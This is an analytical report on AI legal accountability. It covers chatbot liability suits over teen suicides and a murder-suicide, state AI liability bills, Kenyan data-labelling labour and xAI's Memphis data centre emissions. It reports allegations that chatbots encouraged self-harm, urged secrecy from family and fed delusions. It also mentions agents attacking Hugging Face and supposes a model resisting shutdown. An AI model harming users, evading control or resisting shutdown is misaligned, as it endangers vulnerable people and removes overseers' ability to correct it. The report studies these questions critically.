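In 2024, Air Canada appeared to blame its chatbot for giving a customer wrong information. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had flown. When he sought the difference, the airline denied that it was liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the suggestion remarkable, and made the airline pay. Companies may well be tempted to blame their software, but Air Canada lost, and its defence did not rely on talk of superintelligence.

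Lina Khan and the Zero Trust framework also objected to the idea that AI is too new for existing law. If people believe this, companies can carry on until legislators write new laws, which may take years. On 25 April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division said in a joint statement that their existing powers apply to automated systems just as they apply to other practices. A lender, for example, has to give a rejected applicant reasons even if its software is too complex for it to explain. The Justice Department had already told a court that fair-housing law covers companies whose algorithms screen tenants.

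The agencies were right about the law, but it does little good if officials stop enforcing it. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a practice is unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to. Most complaints about biased software are disparate-impact complaints. Trump objected that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing, an objection that applies whether or not an employer uses software.

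The last part of the claim is that companies offer to check whether their models can help someone make a weapon, and officials accept these voluntary tests in place of duties that an injured person could enforce. This builds on the charge by AI Now and its allies, and by Gebru and Torres, that talk of extinction and safety helps companies avoid accountability. The White House promises of 2023 and the accord of September 2026 gave nobody a right to compensation. But such promises also leave existing rights intact. They leave injured people worse off only if legislators would otherwise have passed a better law, or if the company gets protection from lawsuits in return.

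### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues an AI company over an injury usually relies on negligence, product liability or both. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them a loss the law recognises.

A product-liability claim is more about the product than the company's conduct. The claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a mistake in making a particular item, a flaw in the design of every item, or a missing warning. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay even if it was careful, but in design disputes, courts often ask what a reasonable maker would have done.

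American courts developed product liability rules for things like cars and ladders. They have often treated software as a service, and they have been reluctant to treat words as products at all. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia by two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability didn't extend to the ideas in a book. A chatbot company can therefore cite decades-old cases to argue that its chatbot is a service and that the chatbot's output is only words.

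### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with software that plays characters, in April 2023. He became attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway refused most of the request in her *Order* (2025) of 21 May. As The Dispatch explains, a judge at this stage assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether she could win if they were, so Conway didn't decide what had happened.

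To establish a duty, Garcia argued that the companies could have foreseen the danger. She alleged that in 2021 Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot by Shazeer and De Freitas, citing its safety and fairness policies. She also alleged that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's output. The warning quoted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper over which Gebru left Google. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk.

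On the harder question of defect, Character Technologies argued that the chatbot fell outside strict liability because it was software rather than a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about what the characters expressed. Garcia had made many allegations about design, including that the characters stammered, displayed the dots that indicate a person is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children of 12.

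Conway's distinction makes sense for a feature like the typing dots. It may be hard to apply at a trial, because a language model's design is largely whatever makes it produce some words and not others.

Causation would probably have been the hardest thing to prove. Garcia alleged that within a couple of months her son was withdrawn and had given up basketball, and that he wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. But a therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his troubles to social media. His parents had also taken away his phone five days before he died. A jury would have had to decide whether the app's design was a cause of his death, and how much other factors contributed. Damage was not in serious doubt. Garcia sued for wrongful death and the loss of her son's companionship, though Futurism reports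 that Conway dismissed a separate claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The order matters for concentrated power because Conway kept Google in the case. In May 2023 Google supplied Character Technologies with cloud services and chips in return for a note it could convert into shares. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired the founders. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability in the U.S* discusses the theory against Google, that a company whose model goes into someone else's product can be liable as the maker of a component. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have supplied and financed other developers, and some of those arrangements might expose them to liability if courts widely accepted this theory.

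The defendants relied most heavily on the First Amendment. Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and criticized the defendants for not explaining "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The question went no further in this case because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and Conway's order doesn't bind other judges.

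AI Laws concludes from the order that existing law can deal with AI harms without new doctrines. That is fair when it comes to getting a case to trial. The defendants also did not argue that the danger was unprecedented. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes Character Technologies' motion as calling its chatbots "novel technology", but the company relied on established principles because they favoured it.

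### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California court. They allege defective design, inadequate warnings, negligence and deceptive business practices (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). They say that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family find out and gave him instructions.

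The Raines' most damaging allegation is that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory included their son's age. If this is true, the company can hardly argue that it had no way of noticing the danger.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blamed his misuse of the product and pointed out that its terms forbid users from asking for advice about self-harm. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, and that people he turned to had ignored him.

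The misuse argument looks weak because it generally works only when a maker could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse, and a company that bans questions about self-harm has evidently foreseen that people will ask them. Adam's history is a better defence, but a Californian jury would need to find only that ChatGPT was a substantial cause, not the sole one, and could divide the blame.

No verdict or settlement in Raine has been reported as of late 2026, but similar cases have multiplied. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the Raines' suit, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before it added four more in October. The state's courts have combined many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding.

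Some newer cases are about harm to people who never used the chatbot. In one pair of suits, the families of Stein-Erik Soelberg and of his mother, whom he killed before killing himself, say that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions about her. OpenAI argued that the federal suit over his death should not proceed alongside the state suit over hers. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg rejected this argument in April 2026 because the chatbot might have caused one death without causing the other. In another group of suits, over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026).

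None of the defences reported in these cases relies on existential risk. The companies have argued about free speech, the definition of a product, parallel lawsuits, the limits of their duties and the conduct of the people who died. In Raine, OpenAI blamed the boy rather than an autonomous machine. This isn't surprising, because a defendant who told a jury that its technology might kill everyone would be admitting that it could foresee danger, which would invite the jury to expect great care.

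State officials have used the dangers of AI as grounds for suing OpenAI. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued the company, mainly for making false claims about safety. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same questions. Bernard and Hendrix write that the eight cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Iowa has a separate count about testing autonomous agents. The suits also raise concerns about "rogue" agents. Critics dislike that word because it seems to excuse the builder, though these suits are against the builder.

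The attorneys general also say that OpenAI didn't fulfil a pledge to spend a larger share of its compute on safety research. This is presumably its 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its compute to controlling superintelligence. If so, they are using a promise OpenAI made while warning about superintelligence as evidence that it deceived the public. They have yet to prove any of this, but the suits show that existential-risk framing can increase a company's legal exposure.

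### Bills about catastrophe and bills about immunity

Companies have more freedom in a legislature than in a courtroom because they can ask for the law they want, so the liability claim should find stronger support there. Three bills can be used to test it. Unlike Altman's licensing plan, none of them would have required developers to get permission to build a model.

California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If a violation caused injury or put the public in imminent danger, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages and, for a first violation, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute.

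The bill would not have helped the Raines, because one death is not a mass casualty. In that respect it fits the critics' complaint that catastrophe bills neglect present harms, but it expressly preserved people's rights under other laws. It is also an awkward example for the liability claim, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, co-sponsored it. Anthropic won amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

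Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Critics of existential-risk framing often make a similar argument. Here, the argument helped defeat a bill that would have made the biggest developers more accountable.

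SB 813 began as a bill to limit liability. Its March 2025 version would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured somebody, certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, calls this "near total immunity". The certifying organisations would have had to plan for risks such as weapons of mass destruction and models that escape their developers' control. This version is the best example of the exchange that the critics describe, because a company could have passed a test largely about catastrophe and used the result to defeat a claim about an ordinary injury.

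The committee's staff warned that if a certified chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the family could not recover damages. Adam Raine died in the month they wrote this. The staff also thought that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

Existential risk was one of their reasons for opposing immunity. They quoted the pause letter at length and argued that "potentially existential risks", together with the spread of AI into every part of life, called for stronger incentives to be careful. This is the opposite of what the liability claim predicts. The lobbying was also more complicated than the claim suggests, because the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill alongside lawyers for injured consumers. The business groups disliked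 the plan for outside certifiers, even though certified companies would have been immune.

After the April hearing, the bill's author replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, so that a court would assume a certified developer had been careful unless evidence showed otherwise. Later amendments removed that too. The text that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* finds this phrase unclear but suggests that an audit could help a defendant. The clause probably adds little, because defendants can already tell a court that they followed good industry practice. OpenAI supported the final version, which contains no immunity, but lost nothing by doing so because the audits are voluntary.

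CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* describes SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI backed. Under the bill, a developer would not be responsible for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1 billion of property damage, if it had published safety and transparency plans and hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", while OpenAI presented it as part of a consistent safety framework across the states.

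Under the bill, a family could still have sued for negligence if a developer's carelessness contributed to one death, but if it contributed to 100, the families would, perversely, have had to prove recklessness. The bill doesn't quite fit the liability claim, because the company would have escaped responsibility for a future catastrophe, not for the harms that chatbots are already accused of causing. Still, it is a very clear example of what critics mean when they say that companies use safety documents as a shield. It offered legal protection in return for a published safety plan, and the definition of a catastrophe determined who would get that protection.

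SB 3444 does not appear to have passed. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires published plans and independent audits. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $3 million. OpenAI takes in that much in about 40 minutes, based on the revenue reported for it in August 2026.

| Bill | Harm in question | Effect on an injured person's lawsuit | Fate |
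|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | Left existing claims alone and let the state sue | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Any personal injury or property damage | Certified developer protected unless misconduct was intentional | Amended |
| California SB 813, as signed | Any harm | An audit is evidence but doesn't decide the case | Law, September 2026 |
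| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Developer with published plans liable only for intent or recklessness | No sign that it passed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks | No new right to sue | Law, July 2026 |

### Wanting stricter liability because of catastrophe

Many people who fear a catastrophe want companies to be easier to sue. The Future of Life Institute asked for liability in the pause letter. In 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, demanded both civil and criminal liability. Criminal liability would matter to executives because they can't insure themselves against prison as they can against damages.

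Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the most detailed proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He starts from the problem that ordinary damages give a company too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes, because it can't pay damages greater than its assets and no one would be left to sue it after human extinction.

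Weil wants strict liability for the most dangerous kinds of AI development, so that an injured person wouldn't have to prove carelessness. He also wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, but no company could pay $10 trillion. Suppose also that the same flaw has a one-in-100 chance of causing a small accident that a court can deal with. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, the developer's expected extra cost is one hundredth of that, or $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to spend up to $10 million on preventing the disaster.

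The first probability is the weak point, because experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by factors of thousands. If the true figure in this example were one in a billion, the award should be $1 million. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional. Weil's plan would probably need legislation, and perhaps a more receptive Supreme Court.

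Whatever its practical difficulties, Weil's plan shows that fear of catastrophe doesn't naturally lead to leniency. Under his rules, a company would pay more for a present harm if it hinted at a future one. The plan wouldn't help everyone the critics worry about, though. When a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager against its developer's intentions, it arguably reveals a failure of control that could be disastrous in a more capable system. But the victims of a program that rejects too many Black tenants would get no punitive damages on this basis, because that harm reveals little about the risk of extinction.

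### Where the gaps come from

Industries have often won protection from lawsuits without any talk of human extinction. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for their users' posts, and in 2005 it shielded gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. AI companies would presumably have lobbied for similar protection even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

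The main gaps in the law also have other explanations. The doubt about whether software is a product comes from older cases. Federal agencies pursue fewer cases about biased algorithms because the Trump administration rejects the legal theory behind them. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive, which the Future of Life Institute had supported, because it saw no prospect of agreement. European leaders were then worried mostly about competitiveness. A separate European directive treats software as a product, and member states had until December 2026 to adopt it. Companies have weakened liability rules mainly by talking about innovation, fragmented regulation and China.

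Existential-risk framing is the reason SB 1047 and SB 315 dealt with catastrophes, and it supplied the test that would have earned immunity under the first version of SB 813. It may also have made legislators less willing to pass other bills, but nobody has shown this, and California passed laws on chatbots and deepfakes in the same years. None of the bills that became law took away a claim that an injured person already had. The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary lobbying and older law explain the gaps better than the framing does. Internal documents could change this conclusion, for instance if they showed that a company had raised extinction to block a bill about hiring software.

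The law also serves some people worse than the families in the chatbot cases. A child's death can bring damages large enough for a law firm to take the case without charging the parents in advance, and the chat logs preserve the evidence. If a program wrongly turns someone down for a flat, that person may lose a few thousand dollars and may never learn that a program made the decision. Such people depend on agencies like the four that signed the April 2023 statement, but those agencies now have orders to look for intent, which software doesn't have.

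## Data workers in Kenya and the account of AI as extraction

Some critics of existential-risk framing start with the workers who prepare the material AI learns from. These workers are often employed by a contractor on another continent and never deal with the company that sells the product. They have less recourse than a tenant turned down by biased software, who can at least complain in the country where the landlord does business. The critics describe AI as an industry that takes minerals, energy, water, labour and data from people and places with little say in the matter, a view that might be called the extraction account.

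### From the mine to the voice assistant

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) traces a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from the mine to the rubbish dump. AI Now published the map and essay jointly with SHARE Lab, Joler's research group. A woman in an advertisement asks the Echo to turn on the hall lights. To answer her, Amazon relies on miners, smelters, factory workers, ships, data centres and people who label training data. She also supplies data, because Amazon keeps her commands and learns from what she does next, such as repeating a question that the Echo misunderstood.

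Crawford and Joler admit that a full accounting of the costs is "almost impossible". Intel had over 19,000 suppliers to check and needed more than four years to make sure its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo.

Much of what they found about minerals applies to electronics in general. They describe the lithium under Bolivia's salt flats, but the Echo plugs into the wall and needs a lithium battery only if the owner adds a portable base. By their figures, an electric car uses almost 900 times as much lithium as a smartphone. They also calculate that a child miner in the Congo would have to work for more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos made in a day in early 2018. The arithmetic is right, but the figure for Bezos comes from an index of billionaires' wealth, and his wealth rose with Amazon's share price. Amazon's value depended much more on shopping and cloud computing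 than on smart speakers.

Crawford and Joler say that a key difference between AI and other consumer technology is that AI relies on vast amounts of text, images and video made by people. The extraction account should therefore be most informative about data.

Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) extended the analysis from one device to the whole industry. She calls AI "a registry of power" because building it at scale takes so much capital that it serves those who are already dominant. When the book came out, she was a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research (MIT Technology Review, 2021). Her career is a small counterexample to Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry learn to praise its technology.

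### A different place to look for danger

Crawford asks what a system optimises, for whom, and who gets to decide, while people who worry about existential risk ask what a future system might do. *On Tools and Ploughshares*, a HASTAC review, quotes the book's conclusion, where she rejects a view that "locates power solely within the technology itself". The reviewer applies this to both doomers and accelerationists. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Crawford and Alex Campolo had earlier named one source of this view, which is that people claim superhuman accuracy for a system while also saying that nobody can fully explain how it works. People who see AI as a mysterious force are presumably less likely to ask about the company's contracts.

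Crawford opens her book with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900. Hans was watching his questioners, who unconsciously relaxed when his hoof taps reached the right number. Investigators became suspicious because he usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The story is a good warning about careless tests, but it now counts against Crawford's claim that AI is not intelligent, since current models can solve problems whose answers the person asking doesn't know. She also writes that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training, which is true but doesn't limit what they can do after training.

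In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, Williams, Miceli and Gebru wrote in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* that "talk of sentient machines" distracts people from holding companies accountable for exploiting workers. As an example, they pointed to the publicity for a Google engineer who believed that a chatbot was sentient. The example does not show that editors would otherwise have covered data labellers. They also state, without argument, that superintelligent machines are "far from reality".

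Williams and Miceli later wrote for the Social Science Research Council that any present or future harm from AI results directly from "deliberate human decisions". People do decide to build these systems, but a deliberate decision can have unintended results, as when the operators at Chernobyl ran a test that ended in an explosion. Loss of control over AI would be an accident of this kind, so the statement does not rule it out, though it seems meant to answer that fear.

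### What Sama's workers did for OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet. That was too much text to clean by hand, so OpenAI wanted a second model that could recognise such language, and it needed people to label examples to train it.

Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama for labelling. Sama is a San Francisco company that employs labellers in Kenya, Uganda and India and markets itself as an "ethical AI" company. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled the passages in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed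 four of the workers.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers, who earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Sama disputed several of the findings.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
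| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, with therapists available at any time |

Sama wouldn't tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. It pointed out that the $12.50 also covered premises, benefits and supervisors, so the difference between that and the workers' pay wasn't all profit. The dispute over workload matters because some passages ran well over 1,000 words. A worker has about two minutes for each passage at 250 a shift and almost eight at 70.

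All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It had also begun collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and said it stopped because OpenAI had added illegal categories. OpenAI said it never meant to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Managers had given the workers a different explanation, that TIME had just exposed Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to tasks without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to spare staff such material, the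 staff answered that the work was "a way to provide for our families".

OpenAI built the resulting detector into ChatGPT to stop harmful text before users saw it, so the workers' labour made the product safer for everyone else. A law that required companies to filter such text would protect children, but it might also create more jobs like these, so it ought to limit workers' exposure and give them a right to proper care.

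Better pay would have cost OpenAI very little. At $240 a month, 36 workers would earn about $43,000 over the five months from November to March. OpenAI could have doubled that for less than the cost of a new hire in San Francisco. This makes the low pay harder to excuse. It also weakens the argument by Williams and her colleagues that companies couldn't spread harmful technology as quickly if they weren't allowed to exploit workers, since paying fair wages in Nairobi would not have slowed OpenAI down.

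### Courts and unions

Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* reports that TIME's earlier investigation of Facebook moderation at Sama led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. The following year, more than 180 moderators sued over losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024. Neither case appears to have reached a judgment on the merits. Both are about Facebook rather than OpenAI, but a ruling that a foreign client can be liable for working conditions at its contractor would matter to any AI company that buys labelled data.

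In the larger case, a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators, all from one workplace. This number can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators in general, because these were plaintiffs who had agreed to be assessed.

Kenyan senators meanwhile considered a bill that would have made the outsourcing company, rather than its foreign client, liable for workers' claims. President William Ruto wanted to attract more outsourcing jobs. The bill would have let foreign clients escape responsibility in the way the liability claim describes, but its supporters justified it with jobs and did not need to mention extinction. Outsourcing already helps companies deny responsibility, as when OpenAI referred questions about pay to Sama.

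More than 150 workers voted in Nairobi in May 2023 to form a union of content moderators. In 2025, Kenyan labellers launched a Data Labelers Association, and moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance at a meeting in Nairobi. Williams and her colleagues had recommended cooperation across borders. Such cooperation matters because a union in one country has little power if the client can move its work to another. After Sama gave up Meta's moderation, the work went to other contractors, including one in Ghana, where workers soon made similar complaints.

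Pay in 2025 and 2026 is poorly documented. There seem to be no newer payslips as detailed as those Perrigo obtained, so nobody can say confidently whether the publicity raised wages.

### Data workers as researchers

Miceli, a sociologist who had studied data workers in Argentina, Bulgaria and Syria, launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in 2024 with DAIR and two institutions in Berlin. It takes its name from a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. The Inquiry's researchers are data workers, who choose the questions, interview colleagues and decide how to present the results, in essays, films, podcasts or comics. The academics pay and support them. The first group, of about fifteen, included people in Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany.

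A moderator, particularly one who has signed a confidentiality agreement, is likely to tell a former colleague things she wouldn't tell a professor. The workers who do the interviews also know what to ask about quotas, rejected tasks and unpaid waiting. But the organisers didn't choose participants at random, and some of the researchers also campaign for better conditions. Their reports are good evidence that certain practices exist and of how they work, but can't show how common those practices are.

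Perrigo's investigation is similarly limited, because he interviewed roughly one in nine of the workers on a single project that dealt with unusually disturbing text. Most labelling, such as drawing boxes around cars, is duller and less harmful. Some data workers are well paid, such as the lawyers, doctors and programmers in rich countries whom AI companies now hire to write and check difficult answers. Williams and her colleagues write of "millions of underpaid workers" but offer no survey to support the number.

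The comparison with local wages is also mixed. Perrigo reports that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, more than most of the OpenAI team took home. Their pay was after tax and minimum wages are normally before tax, so the real gap was smaller. Years before the OpenAI contract, economists at MIT began a randomised trial of Sama's training programme in Nairobi. About three years later, people offered both training and a job referral were earning more than the control group. Sama's jobs may therefore have been better than many of the alternatives, and the workers' dismay at losing the contract suggests that they thought so too, but that doesn't excuse paying people less than a receptionist to read about child abuse all day.

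### Taking text and images

In her interview with MIT Technology Review, Crawford criticised developers who "rip out as much data off the internet as you can" and treat it as the truth about the world. Andrew Strait, an AI ethicist whom Perrigo quotes, complained that companies use much of this data without credit or consent.

Extraction is an imperfect word for this, because copying a novel doesn't use it up the way mining uses up lithium. The author may still lose sales to a machine that writes similar books, or may object to a company profiting from the work without asking. Photographs raise another issue, because people who shared them with friends didn't agree to help build facial recognition. Williams and her colleagues report that Syrian refugees in Bulgaria supplied selfies labelled by race, gender and age for this purpose. In such jobs, workers provide both the labour and the data.

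American judges have treated the question as one of copyright. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case. He stressed that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that others might succeed with better evidence.

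The settlement supports the charge that a leading company took things it had no right to take. But copyright helps only some of the people the extraction account is about. Authors get part of the $3,000, after lawyers' fees and often a publisher's share, while people who wrote forum posts or tagged photographs get nothing. Payment on this scale could also make the industry more concentrated, because a new competitor couldn't afford the $1.5 billion that Anthropic can. Critics who want developers to pay for data would need to address this, for example with lower fees for small companies.

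### Does "extraction" add anything?

Ordinary outsourcing explains nearly everything about the Kenyan case. A company in a rich country hires a contractor in a poor one, the contractor pays low wages for unpleasant work, and the company says the contractor is responsible for working conditions. Clothing brands have done this for decades. Literary Hub's *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms* describes data workers as being as precarious as factory workers, and a sympathetic reviewer of Crawford's book at AI and Faith concludes that AI extracts labour much as other technologies have long done. Better wages, unions and liability for the client, the familiar remedies for outsourcing, therefore apply here too.

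The extraction account becomes even less specific to AI as it expands to cover more workers. Williams and her colleagues extend it to Amazon's delivery drivers, whom the company monitors with software. Williams used to be one, and she and many other drivers buckled their seat belts behind their backs because fastening them at up to 300 stops a day would have put them behind schedule. This is a shocking effect of automated management, but the drivers were not building AI.

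The extraction account also doesn't explain why anyone set out to build AGI. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Émile Torres says that the profit motive is at most half of the explanation for AI companies, unlike fossil-fuel companies, and that the founders' beliefs about superintelligence are the rest. Extraction does explain how companies came to own valuable systems built partly from the writing and pictures of people they never hired, which outsourcing doesn't.

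None of this is much evidence about the probability of catastrophe. If a highly capable model would resist being switched off, it would do so whether its labellers earned $1.50 an hour or $50. A company that treats its workers well could still build a dangerous system. Crawford's question of who decides is relevant to both labour conditions and safety, since the same executives choose how much to spend on labellers and how long to test a model before release. But knowing who decides isn't enough to estimate how likely the tests are to miss something.

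Working conditions could affect safety, because a filter depends on accurate labels and a tired person with two minutes for each passage will make mistakes. One Sama worker had to label a story in which a character at first clearly didn't consent to sex and later seemed to respond. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence, but the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

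## Data centres in Memphis and Chile: power, water and local consent

The extraction account covers people who live near data centres as well as data workers. The neighbours have one advantage, which is that a company usually needs permission from their own government to build near them. This requirement has made a difference at two sites, xAI's in Memphis, Tennessee, and one that Google has planned since 2019 in Cerrillos, an industrial district of Santiago, Chile.

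### Colossus and its turbines

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX now owns, trains and runs its chatbot Grok in two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports plans for about 860,000 Nvidia GB300 processors.

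The local grid couldn't supply so much power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI ran up to 35 of them at Colossus 1. The civil-rights organisation NAACP said the turbines had no permits, and xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the rest. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It had at least 27 there in April 2026, 59 in July and 69 by October.

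Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in 2025 that these turbines could run for up to 12 months without air permits because they stood on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), the regulator has since given some of them five more months because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, are late. It maintains that the temporary ones comply with state rules. The first 27 turbines alone could produce 495 MW, far more than a building-site generator, for which a trailer exemption makes sense.

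In its complaint, the NAACP estimated that those 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). Its later figures are higher, at more than 5,000, 400 and 47 tons, mostly because they cover more turbines. These are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of the air people breathe, and no court has tested them.

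The evidence of harm so far is mixed. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around Colossus 1 had risen by 79% since xAI arrived. Tests commissioned by the city of Memphis that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the testers sampled only briefly and didn't measure ozone, which nitrogen oxides help to form. Peaks can be short, and illness depends largely on exposure over years, so neither result shows how much the turbines have damaged anyone's health. But the possible emissions are large enough to justify the review that a permit would have required.

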